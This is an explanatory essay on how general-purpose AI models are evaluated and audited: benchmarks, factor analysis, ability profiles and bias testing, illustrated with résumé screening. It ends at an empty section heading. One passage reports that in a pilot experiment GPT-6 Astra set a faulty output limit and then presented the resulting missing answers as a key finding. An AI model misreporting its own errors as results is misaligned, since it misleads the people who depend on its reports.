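# Evaluating and auditing general-purpose AI models across their many uses

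## How testing changes when a model has no single task

General-purpose AI models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text, images and other data, and can then do many jobs, from answering questions to writing software. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a long report from Stanford University, gave them their other name, foundation models. Thousands of products now run on a few of these models, and many of those products come from companies that had no part in the training. The usual methods for testing AI were developed earlier, for task-specific systems, which a company trains and sells for one defined job, such as scoring loan applications.

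An employer with several thousand job applications to read can buy a classifier, a program that only sorts applications into "interview" or "reject". Or it can use a general-purpose model, the same one that other people use to write bedtime stories or code. In both cases, the employer worries about whether the program will pick suitable people and treat them fairly, but the evidence that could settle this differs a good deal between the two.

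### From training to an applicant's rejection

Engineers build the classifier by supervised learning. They collect past applications, label each with the outcome they want the program to predict, and adjust the program until its outputs match those outcomes. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) define a task-specific system by this kind of training, in which someone has a task in mind and the training data express it.

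A general-purpose model starts without such a task. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict hidden or upcoming words in enormous amounts of text, and adjusts its weights (the numerical strengths of its internal connections) until it predicts them well. This is called self-supervised learning because the text supplies its own answers, so nobody has to label it. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). To fill gaps in arbitrary text, the model has to form some internal representation of how words relate. Wang and colleagues attribute the model's generality to this representation, which also works for tasks that no one trained the model to do.

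Next, in post-training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers, or rewards outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check. Someone then combines the model with other software, and Bengio and colleagues call the result a system. In their example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

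Adaptation means whatever turns a model into an application, including instructions, further training, tools, filters and an interface. It can be as slight as a paragraph of instructions. Telling the model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no makes it a crude screening tool, and a different paragraph makes it a storyteller, without changing any of its weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, does change the weights. But Wang and colleagues point out that people can fine-tune a model without knowing how its developer built it, and that the developer need not know what they will do with it. Bommasani and colleagues chose the word "foundation" partly to convey that such a model is unfinished. They also warned that applications inherit the defects of the underlying model.

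Several parties stand between the training data and a rejected job applicant. A *developer* trains the model. An *integrator* builds it into a screening product, which an employer, the *deployer*, uses under its own authority. The recruiter who reads the scores is the *user*. The applicant has none of these roles, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses the term "affected stakeholder" for someone in that position. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the European Union's AI Act similarly divides the chain into model providers, system providers and deployers. Some writers instead use "deployer" for the firm that adapts the model. One company can also have several roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists OpenAI as a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot.

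The knowledge needed to test a general-purpose model is split between its users and its developer. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), users understand their own use best but may not know about limitations discovered earlier in the supply chain. A firm that builds a classifier often works with its customer and knows what the classifier is for, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee many of its uses.

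### The held-out test

Suppose the employer has 10,000 past applications, each with a record of whether a recruiter invited the applicant to interview. The engineers pick 2,000 of them at random and set them aside as the *held-out test set*. They train the classifier on the other 8,000, run it on the test set, and compare its outputs with the recruiters' decisions.

Suppose the recruiters had invited 400 of the 2,000 applicants. The classifier finds 300 of these and wrongly adds 200 others. It is right about 1,700 applications, an accuracy of 85%. Its recall, the share of invited applicants that it found, is 75%. The engineers need both figures, since a program that rejected everybody would reach 80% accuracy with a recall of zero. The measured accuracy also depends partly on which applications happened to be drawn for the test. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* cases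 is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), here about 0.8 percentage points, so the accuracy on a very large pool of similar applications is probably between 83% and 87%. If the records include sex or race, the engineers can calculate the same figures for each group and look for disparate impact, a pattern in which the system benefits or burdens one group more than another.

This is all *behavioural evaluation*, in which the tester gives a system inputs and judges the outputs without looking inside. It works well for the classifier because little changes between the test and the job. The program will receive the same kind of form and return the same kind of answer. If next month's applicants resemble last year's, their applications will differ from the held-out ones only by chance.

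A held-out test set can become less reliable with repeated use, because engineers may end up tuning their program to its quirks, a fault known as overfitting. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) checked for this in over one hundred machine-learning competitions on Kaggle by comparing the rankings on a heavily used test set with the final rankings on data used only once. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting, so the method is more robust than theory had led engineers to expect.

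The developer of a general-purpose model can hold back some text and measure how well the model predicts the next word. This is a fair test of the pre-training task, but it shows almost nothing about how well the model will assess applicants for an employer or write stories for a parent. Evaluators therefore use a *benchmark*, a fixed and standardised set of tasks on which they can compare many models. However, these tasks may not be truly held out. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems observes that these models train on huge crawls of the internet, so an evaluator does not know, and cannot control, whether a model has already trained on material like the test. A worse model may score higher because it has seen more of that material. Hardt's remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before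 comparing them. This makes the comparison fairer, but it no longer measures the model that people actually use.

### Target, scope and reproducibility

Wang and colleagues attribute the success of task-specific evaluation to three properties. It has a self-evident *target*, because the system's training task is also its job. It has a bounded *scope*, because evaluators can define the inputs the system will meet and the purpose it will serve. It is *reproducible*, because a second evaluator with the same inputs, outputs and metrics can confirm the result. They argue that general-purpose evaluation loses all three. Their argument is stronger in some parts than in others when applied to the example of applications, stories and code.

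A general-purpose model as a whole has no single target to test against. For bedtime stories, there is no set of correct answers. A parent cares whether the story suits a four-year-old, and an author may care whether it borrows too much from a published book. Code comes closer to having a right answer, since a program either passes its tests or fails them, but working code can still contain security holes. Results on stories and code don't show whether the model ranks accountants sensibly, and an average of all three scores wouldn't measure how well the model does at any actual use.

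Evaluators respond by measuring abilities such as reasoning or language understanding. According to *Just aware enough* (2026), the researcher José Hernández-Orallo argued that specialised systems call for task-oriented evaluation and more general ones for ability-oriented evaluation. But Wang and colleagues call the relationship between measured capabilities and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous". Whether it holds depends on whether the model behaves like a single system or like a collection of separate ones.

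Evaluators can, however, define a right answer when they test a model for a specific use. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, did this for résumé screening. They took 14 job descriptions from the Indian labour market and had a language model write a résumé for each that met every requirement. Then they produced variants with up to three required qualifications removed or up to three preferred ones added, 210 résumés in all. Because they controlled these changes, they knew that removing a required qualification should never improve an evaluation. Creating this test took work, including a review by fifteen specialists, whose average agreement score was 81%. The right answers are artificial, since they aren't based on real hiring outcomes, but a general-purpose model can still be tested against them.

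Scope suffers most. The classifier accepts a form with fixed fields, but the general-purpose model accepts any text, so no list of intended inputs covers what a parent might type at bedtime. Even within screening, the inputs have changed because applicants now use general-purpose models to write their letters. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine models score them. For a given candidate and job, the scores depended on which model had written the letter, and several of the nine favored letters they had written themselves.

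The effect was modest. When the scoring models saw only the letters, the most favoured writing model gained an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. When they also saw the candidate's CV, the largest average gain fell to 0.12. But with the most adverse pairing of writing models, about two of twenty-five stronger candidates lost their places to weaker ones solely because of which model wrote the letter. Testers of classifiers did not have to check for this bias, because a classifier does not write cover letters that it might then score too highly.

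Although language models can give a different answer each time, evaluation results repeat well enough when the set-up is fixed. Pagan and colleagues ran every evaluation four times, and the average standard deviation of the scores was half a point or less for every scoring model. The difficulty for reproducibility is that two evaluators can choose different but reasonable set-ups, even when they test the same model on the same résumés.

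Roy and colleagues show how much the choice of answer format can affect a result. They had four models assess résumés in six formats, including a shortlist-or-reject decision, a score out of 100, and a comparison of two candidates. For a backend software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave the baseline résumé an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed and rose to 81.2 when three preferred ones were added. When asked for a shortlist-or-reject decision, the same model shortlisted every version every time. An evaluator who used only that format would report that the model ignores qualifications, even though its scores change with them. The order of the résumés also affected comparisons. All four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first.

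Results also go out of date. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same test on fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates, identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans, and asked whether to call each candidate. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured the White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model showed either no significant gap or a gap in the other direction, of up to 3.01 points. OpenAI's later models went from favouring Black-sounding names by 0.61 points to showing no detectable gap. An employer who tested in 2023 and kept correcting for that result would later have been correcting in the wrong direction.

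That study includes only one model from 2023, so the claim that a whole generation leaned one way rests on a single case. It also used the yes-or-no format, which Roy and colleagues found less sensitive than scores to real differences in qualifications. If the format is also less sensitive to names, scores might show gaps in some of the cases where the study found none. The two studies are hard to combine because their figures do not match even though both were done carefully, which is an example of the reproducibility problem.

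### Where the contrast is too sharp

Wang and colleagues concede that task-specific evaluation has technical and institutional challenges of its own. The concession deserves more room than they give it.

The target looked self-evident because somebody had already chosen it, perhaps without much thought, when they decided what to record. The employer's 10,000 records show whom its recruiters invited, not who would have done the job well. If the recruiters passed over good applicants because of their names, a classifier that copies those decisions gets a high score for doing so. In a field experiment that Gao and colleagues used as their template, researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms and found that the callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for applicants with White-sounding names.

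The cases a classifier handles can also change. If the employer opens an office in another country, or a recession changes who applies, the program will assess people unlike those in its training data. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting errors an out-of-distribution failure. Hardt notes that accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even when the two are similar, although the ranking of models carries over surprisingly well. So the 85% accuracy figure applies only to one employer's files from one period. A second employer who sees it in a brochure learns that the product may be better than its rivals, but little about how often it will be wrong.

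People also misuse narrow systems. A manager can use a score meant for deciding which applications to read first as an automatic cut-off, or apply a classifier for sales staff to nurses. Vendors of single-purpose systems can also be sued. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software virtually all Fortune 500 companies use, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not decide whether the claims are true.

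Testing a general-purpose model can also be more like testing a classifier than this contrast suggests. Roy and colleagues treat readiness for use as a property of the configured system, which includes the model, its screening rules, prompts, answer format and permissions. An employer that fixes all of these, including the model version, can set aside 2,000 of its own job applications and measure accuracy and recall exactly as it would for a classifier. Fixing the set-up restores most of what Wang and colleagues say is lost.

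An employer's test of its own set-up applies only to that employer and that set-up. The developer cannot run such a test for every employer, parent and programmer, and testing the model alone leaves out the context in which people get hurt. The employer also has to test again when the developer replaces the model. With a hiring classifier, one party could usually test what mattered, and the result stayed valid until the applicants changed. A general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to test them all, and the work falls to several parties who each have part of the necessary knowledge.

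An *audit* examines a model, an application or an organisation against stated criteria and reports to someone who relies on the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or organisation, from verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true; an audit can use both. *Interpretability* methods explain a model's behaviour through its inputs, training data or internal computation. A researcher might use them to check whether the part of the model that responds to a name on a résumé is also active when the model describes the hero of a bedtime story.

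If a model's behavior in one use is related to its behavior in another, testing one could reveal something about the other and leave testers with less to do. Testers therefore need to know whether good reasoning on one task, or a bias in one setting, predicts anything about the next. Whatever does not carry over has to be tested directly, and since nobody can test everything, someone must decide which uses and which failures to look for. An auditor must also decide whether to examine the model, a screening product built on it, or the employer using that product, as well as which methods to use and how much access to the model's internals to have.

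## Do abilities measured on one task predict performance on another?

Whether a test result carries over to another use depends partly on how a general-purpose model produces its answers. In their 2021 report, Bommasani and colleagues suggested that a model may apply the same general internal computations to many tasks, or it may be closer to a large collection of independent models, each suited to one task. Their example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. They thought the parameters it used for arithmetic probably had little to do with those it used to translate English into French. They expected real models to fall somewhere between the two extremes, but did not say where.

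If a model uses the same mechanisms across tasks, testing it takes fairly little work. An evaluator can test a mechanism where that is easiest, say on sums with known answers, and expect the result to hold when the model adds up the years of experience on a CV. If the model is instead a collection of separate experts, each use needs its own held-out test, and a good result on code gives a hiring manager no reason to trust the model. Researchers can look for shared mechanisms by examining the model's internals, but test scores are much easier to get and also provide evidence, at least for abilities. Biases and safe behaviour may follow a different pattern.

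### Splitting a score into parts

Suppose three models, A, B and C, each take a test in three uses. We can write the score of model *i* in use *j* as

score = *μ* + *m*ᵢ + *t*ⱼ + (*mt*)ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *μ* is the average of all the scores. The model effect *m*ᵢ is how far the model's own average is above or below *μ*. The task effect *t*ⱼ is how far the average score for the use is above or below *μ*, since some tests are easier than others. The model-by-task interaction (*mt*)ᵢⱼ is how much better or worse the model does in this particular use than the first three terms predict, and *e*ᵢⱼ is noise. In the invented figures below, the interaction is in brackets after each score, and noise is zero.

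| | Screening | Stories | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75 (−7) | 85 (+1) | 74 (+6) | 78 |
| Model B | 80 (+6) | 73 (−3) | 57 (−3) | 70 |
| Model C | 67 (+1) | 70 (+2) | 49 (−3) | 62 |
| Average | 74 | 76 | 60 | 70 |

Model A is 8 points better than average and screening is 4 points easier than average, so without an interaction between model and task, A would score 70 + 8 + 4 = 82 at screening, but it scores 75. Model B would score 74 but scores 80. An employer who bought the model with the best average would choose A, even though B is better at screening.

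Task effects shift every model's score equally, so they don't affect the choice between models, though they matter a great deal for deciding whether any of them is good enough. Of the remaining variation in the table, model effects account for 71% and interactions for 29%. Real scores would also contain noise. If each figure were the percentage of 100 questions that a model answered correctly, with different questions for each model, the standard error of B's five-point lead at screening would be 5.9 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 questions each, the standard error would be 1.3 points.

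How many uses need their own test depends on the size of the interactions. Suppose the interactions have a standard deviation of *s* points and are unrelated from one use to the next. An evaluator tests a model in *k* uses and uses its average advantage to predict its score in a new use of known difficulty. Ignoring noise, the typical error of that prediction is *s*√(1 + 1/*k*). With *s* = 5, the error is 7.1 points after one use and 5.1 after twenty-five, and testing in more uses cannot bring it below 5. If *s* were 1, a few tests would be enough for nearly everyone, but if it were 10, any buyer who cared about a ten-point difference would have to run their own test.

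In practice, interactions are probably related. A model that is unusually good at one programming language is likely to be good at another. If so, one test can stand for a whole family of uses, but it is hard to find out which uses belong together.

Current models show interactions of this kind. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, which amounts to an estimate of the model effect. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports scores on this scale of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the mathematics benchmarks alone, Astra scored 170, a record. On software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. These gaps are small, and the index figures move by about as much. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166 in *The Epoch Brief*, compared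 with Lee's 164.

A later version shows the same weakness on a different test, however. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but called it bad at software engineering. GDPx is a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law. They deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate to track the work where the strongest models will matter most. A model effect is always an average over tasks that somebody chose, so a buyer in real estate might reasonably want a different average.

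### Construct validity and factor analysis

People also interpret a benchmark by its name, and a name such as "commonsense reasoning" or "professional work" covers far more than the benchmark's questions. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for properties, such as intelligence, that nobody can observe directly. A valid test of such a property should agree more with other tests of it than with tests of something else, and should predict whatever the property is supposed to affect. AI researchers often don't check for this. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues found some evidence of construct validity in 53.4% of them, and uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models in only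 16%.

Factor analysis is the traditional tool for studying how tests relate. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and explained this by a general factor behind all of them. To apply the idea to AI, we put models in the place of people. Write *z* for a model's score on a benchmark, rescaled so that the average over all models is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. With a single factor,

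*z* = *λf* + *u*

where *f* is the model's standing on the factor, which is the same for every benchmark. The loading *λ* is how strongly this benchmark depends on the factor, and *u* is whatever is peculiar to this benchmark. If two benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, their scores should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The analyst works backwards from the observed correlations to the loadings that would reproduce them. A loading of 0.9 means that the factor accounts for 0.81 of that benchmark's variance, leaving 0.19 unique to it. If four of the benchmarks correlate with each other more than one set of loadings can explain, the analyst adds another factor on which those four load heavily.

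This fits the earlier decomposition quite closely. The general factor is roughly the model effect, the additional factors are interactions that follow a pattern across benchmarks, and *u* combines the remaining interactions with noise.

Factor analysis does little to settle the one-model-or-many question, because it explains differences between models and reveals little about what happens within any one of them. As Zhu notes, strong correlations among benchmarks are equally consistent with one underlying capability and with several that improve together. A developer with more data and computing power may improve a dozen separate mechanisms at once, just as a manufacturer with more money and better engineers may make better vans and better lawnmowers than its rivals, although the two share no parts. A large general factor therefore doesn't show that a single capability underlies a model's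 scores. It does show that scores have so far predicted each other, which is useful to testers for as long as developers keep improving everything together. A developer that trained hard for one benchmark could break the pattern, and testers could not foresee this from the earlier correlations.

### How many factors do benchmarks contain?

The first studies found a strong general factor but disagreed on what other factors there were. According to Zhu's survey of them, Burnell and colleagues (2023) extracted three factors from 29 language models on 27 tasks. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found that the scores of 591 models on twelve tests correlated with each other at 0.73 on average, and that the general factor correlated at about 0.6 with model size, measured by number of parameters. Ruan and colleagues (2024) summarised score tables with a few components, which are similar to factors, and used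 them to predict performance, including on tasks where a model acts as an agent.

Researchers still disagree on how many factors explain benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues (2025) assumed a single dimension and used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on it. Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Kearns (2026) found that one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance on a public leaderboard of open models, and that this factor correlated with model size. When he removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tests fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Some of the disagreement comes from each group's choice of models and tests, but much of it comes from the rule for deciding when to stop adding factors.

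Zhu's own study is the most useful for current models. He copied the leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis on 6 July 2026 and kept 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting of reasoning effort, so the same model can appear several times. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they are meant to resemble paid work. In GDPval, judges compare outputs on professional tasks. Terminal-Bench v2.1 consists of command-line jobs, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test agents that use tools to carry out procedures. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu set four hypotheses and their thresholds in advance, and reported that two of the hypotheses failed.

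To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu used parallel analysis, which compares the data's eigenvalues with those from same-sized tables of random numbers. Each eigenvalue measures how much variance lies along one independent direction in the data, and with twelve standardised benchmarks the eigenvalues add up to twelve. The first was 9.53, or 79.4% of the total. The second was 0.91, less than the 1.57 that chance alone could produce, so parallel analysis supported keeping only one factor. Zhu extracted three anyway to compare their sizes, and the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, the part that the benchmarks share.

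Release date accounts for about half of the variation in that dominant factor (R² = 0.505). After Zhu removed the linear time trend from every benchmark, the factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6%. The drop narrowly missed the 15 points he had specified, and its 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so its true size is very uncertain. With one row per model rather than per configuration, the drop was 24.1 points. Leaderboard rankings therefore partly reflect how recent each model is. Some of that is real progress, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between two models released in the same month.

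The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own, even after the adjustment for date. When Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, they loaded together on one, at 0.84 for GDPval, 1.01 for Terminal-Bench, 0.54 for τ³-Banking and 0.50 for τ²-Bench. That factor is at best loosely economic, because two other tests also loaded on it: a harder version of Terminal-Bench that he had classified as scientific coding (0.82) and a test of broad knowledge that penalises invented answers (0.69).

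### A second test that gives a different answer

Zhu also tested whether scores on an economic benchmark could be predicted from the other eleven benchmarks. He summarised the eleven either as a simple average, the kind of index that leaderboards publish, or as three factors, and used each summary to predict the economic scores. He fitted both versions on four fifths of the models and measured their errors on the remaining fifth, rotating until every model had been held out. He also derived the factors only from the models used for fitting, so that the held-out models could not influence them.

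The simple average explained 77% of the variance in held-out economic scores, and the three factors explained 81%. The mean squared error was 0.037 lower with three factors (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where the variance of the scores is 1. Parallel analysis supports keeping only one factor, but the prediction test shows that there is useful information beyond it. Both results can hold because parallel analysis is a strict test, which keeps a further factor only if it is larger than chance could produce in a table with only 96 rows. A pattern too weak to pass that test can still improve prediction slightly.

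The improvement is also fragile. It appears with ridge regression and elastic net, two methods that add up weighted inputs. With two methods that combine decision trees, using three factors *raised* the error, by 0.23 for random forests and 0.18 for gradient boosting. The tree methods predicted worse than ridge regression even from the single average, and 96 cases is a small sample for them, so I would not take the reversal as evidence that the extra factors aren't real. But the case for several abilities depends on linear methods and a margin of four percentage points.

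The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by 0.048 on average, so the extra information is not specifically economic. When Zhu predicted one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the inputs. He notes that he did not run the harder test of withholding all four at once.

Release date and other basic facts about timing and scale explained 46% by themselves. Adding the average score raised this to 77%, so the score explained a little under three fifths of what was left. This rough calculation better reflects the position of a buyer comparing models of similar age and size, for whom the published index is considerably less informative than the 77% suggests. The index will usually separate a strong model from a weak one, but it is much less reliable for choosing among the top few.

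### From benchmarks to other tasks

Zhu's tests use only benchmark scores from one leaderboard. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tried to go beyond this by studying *criterion validity*, which is whether a test predicts some outcome outside itself. They gave 23 models four well-known commonsense benchmarks, along with revised versions meant to fix faults in the originals. Then they measured the same models on eight tasks that require unstated background knowledge, such as recognising sarcasm, working out what a speaker implies, and tracking what happens to objects in a story.

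Commonsense scores could correlate with performance on other tasks simply because better models are better at everything. Gevers and Daelemans therefore added three benchmarks of grammar, science and formal reasoning as controls. They trained a predictor on five model families, tested it on a sixth, and checked whether adding commonsense scores made its predictions more accurate than using model size and the controls alone. The scores clearly helped with a task about characters who hold false beliefs and with TRIP, which concerns the physical plausibility of events. They helped somewhat with presupposition, which is what a sentence takes for granted. For three other tasks the benefit depended on the metric, and predictions remained poor for sarcasm and one test of emotions and intentions.

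Gevers and Daelemans found little evidence that benchmarks best predict the kinds of tasks they are named for. A social reasoning benchmark, for example, would be expected to predict performance on social tasks better than on physical ones. Most repairs to the benchmarks left the ranking of models nearly unchanged, and none substantially improved the prediction of other tasks. A repaired benchmark may well be a better test of its own questions, but an employer cannot assume that it better predicts performance on other tasks.

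Some of the failures may be due to noise. The test of emotions and intentions had only 31 items, which gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points for a model that gets half of them right. But noise can't explain all the failures, since TRIP and the sarcasm task each had about 100 items and only TRIP was predictable. The 23 models are also small or old by current standards, with openly available weights and between 1 and 72 billion parameters. The eight tasks are still multiple-choice tests, and the researchers scored them by the probability that a model assigned to each answer, which is not how people use chatbots at work.

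### From benchmarks to work

Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, has compared benchmark scores with performance on its own staff's work. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described tasks that Epoch does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong and colleagues judged each output by the rubric they would use for an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. According to Mantell and Stewart, the test covered eleven tasks and six models. The two leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. They also had similar scores on the index, so for these two models, the benchmarks roughly matched performance on Epoch's tasks at that point.

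Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the index, at least eight points above its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch, none met the standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest index scores.

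An index can mislead a buyer by overstating how ready every model is for work, or by ranking the models wrongly. Epoch's results are mainly evidence of overstatement. In October, Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. If that is true of all models, it is a task effect. Benchmarks favour clearly defined tasks because these are easy to grade, so they would overstate every model's readiness, but the ranking could still be correct. If the gap instead differs between models, there is an interaction between model and task, and two models that tie on the index could differ on the work. The October averages show no such difference between the two leaders, but averages can hide one if the models are strong on different tasks.

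A benchmark of short questions would probably not reveal the failures that Hong and colleagues describe. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit that was too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was asked for a chart in Epoch's style and given many examples, but it included so much information that the chart was hard to read.

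Small differences in accuracy on single steps can also become large differences over a long job. Suppose a job has fifty steps, each must succeed, and errors are independent and never corrected. A model that gets 98% of steps right finishes the job 36% of the time, while a model that gets 99% right finishes 61% of the time. Real jobs usually allow some correction, so the effect will be weaker, but it is one reason to expect larger interactions in work than in benchmarks.

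Epoch's evidence is also limited, because it covers only eleven tasks, all from one research organisation. A model can also raise its score by meeting the easier items of a rubric without producing work that is much closer to usable. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce acceptable charts on most first tries. Removing solved tasks keeps the test difficult but also lowers the average, so the scores don't measure the share of Epoch's work that AI can do. Even so, of all these studies, Epoch's comes closest to measuring what an employer wants to know.

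### Measuring abilities instead of tasks

Nobody can test every use, but every use may draw on a manageable number of abilities, such as reasoning over several steps or knowing a subject. One approach is to measure how much of each ability a task demands and how much a model has, then predict success where the model's ability exceeds the demand. For example, writing a bedtime story takes little specialist knowledge but a fair sense of what a four-year-old will follow, while screening accountants takes a lot of specialist knowledge and almost no understanding of young children.

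The best-developed version of this approach comes from José Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics for rating the demands of an individual question. A language model applies the rubrics, so the method can cover thousands of questions. For each kind of demand, the evaluators plot a model's success rate against the level of demand, and define its ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. They applied this method to 15 language models and 63 tasks. Predictors that used the demand ratings were better than those that used the question's text at predicting whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. The advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks absent from the predictor's training data.

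Demand ratings are more useful to a tester than factor analysis. Factors come from correlations across a population of models and can change when new models join it. A demand rating describes the question itself, so an evaluator can use it with one model and a new task. Demand ratings could also explain interactions between model and task. Model B might beat model A at screening because screening demands something that B has more of. If so, a tester who knows the demands could expect that result.

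This evidence comes from benchmark questions, however, and is hard to extend to real work. Gevers and Daelemans chose eight tasks that seemed to need the same kinds of reasoning as their benchmarks, but the expected matches mostly did not appear. Their benchmarks were much cruder than the 18 scales, so this does not refute the approach, but it is a warning that a plausible description of what a task requires can easily predict nothing. A rubric can also rate only the demands that its author thought of.

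Performance can depend on details of the deployment context that are not ordinary demands of the task. In the résumé study by Roy and colleagues, the answer format alone determined whether MiniMax-M3's verdicts reflected missing qualifications. The résumés and the job were the same and so, on any sensible scale, were the knowledge and reasoning needed to judge them. To predict performance, an ability profile would have to include scales for such details, and there may be a great many of them.

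Epoch's tasks would make a good trial. An evaluator could rate the tasks' demands, measure the abilities of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on ordinary benchmarks, and publish a prediction of each model's results before anyone graded the work. If the profiles predicted which model would do better on which tasks, and were more accurate than the general index, an employer would have good grounds for replacing many separate tests with one profile. Until a profile passes such a trial, an employer can reasonably use benchmark scores to shortlist models, but still has to try the shortlisted ones on its own applications. Even a fully accurate profile would describe only what a model can do. A model that is able to assess applicants well may tend to do something else, and an applicant could lose a job as a result.

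## Do biases, values and safe behaviour carry over between uses?

Tests of ability measure the best a model can do. A *disposition* is what a model tends to do when it has several options. For example, a capable model asked for a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be a carpenter can make the child a boy or a girl with equal ease, and neither choice is a mistake. If 27 out of 30 stories are about boys, the model has a disposition that no accuracy score would reveal. A single story tells a tester little about this disposition, so the tester has to estimate a rate from many.

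Such rates can also be split into a model effect and an interaction between model and task, as scores were earlier. If the model effect dominates, a model that tends to make carpenters male in stories will also rank male carpenters higher when it screens job applications, and a publisher and an employer could use the same test of gender bias. There is less reason to expect this for biases than for abilities, which tend to improve together. Both biases may reflect stereotypes in the training text, but post-training could easily correct one and miss the other.

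### Intrinsic and extrinsic tests

Researchers met the same problem in much simpler programs. Word2vec, from 2013, gives every word one fixed list of numbers, an *embedding*, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. The Word Embedding Association Test, which Caliskan and colleagues published in 2017, compares the embeddings of a group of words, such as occupations, with those of words such as "he" and "she". It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If "carpenter" has a cosine of 0.5 with "he" and 0.3 with "she", the embeddings associate carpenters more with men than with women.

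In 2020 Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues called measures of this kind *intrinsic*, because these measures use only the model's internal state. An *extrinsic* test measures bias in a task that a program performs using the embeddings, such as detecting hate speech or working out whom a pronoun refers to. Intrinsic tests take less work, since one test could in principle cover every program built on the same embeddings. But studies that compared the two mostly found that intrinsic results were poor predictors of extrinsic ones.

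*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) traces how the distinction then blurred. In modern language models a word's embedding changes with the text around it, so there is no fixed list of embeddings to examine. Some researchers began to call a test intrinsic if it used the probabilities a model gives to words in a sentence, but those probabilities determine what the model writes, so they are also a kind of behaviour. Others used the two terms for tests before and after fine-tuning. Ladhak and colleagues (2023), for example, first checked whether a model could state a person's nationality. Then they put a Japanese name into a Frenchman's biography and counted how often a fine-tuned version's summaries called him Japanese.

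The same test can therefore be intrinsic in one paper and extrinsic in another. For a tester, how closely the test resembles a real use matters more. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering is extrinsic by most definitions because the model answers questions, but few people would ask a model to guess whether an unnamed girl or boy is better at maths. Google and Anthropic have both reported lower bias scores on this benchmark as improvements in their models.

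### Counting carpenters in bedtime stories

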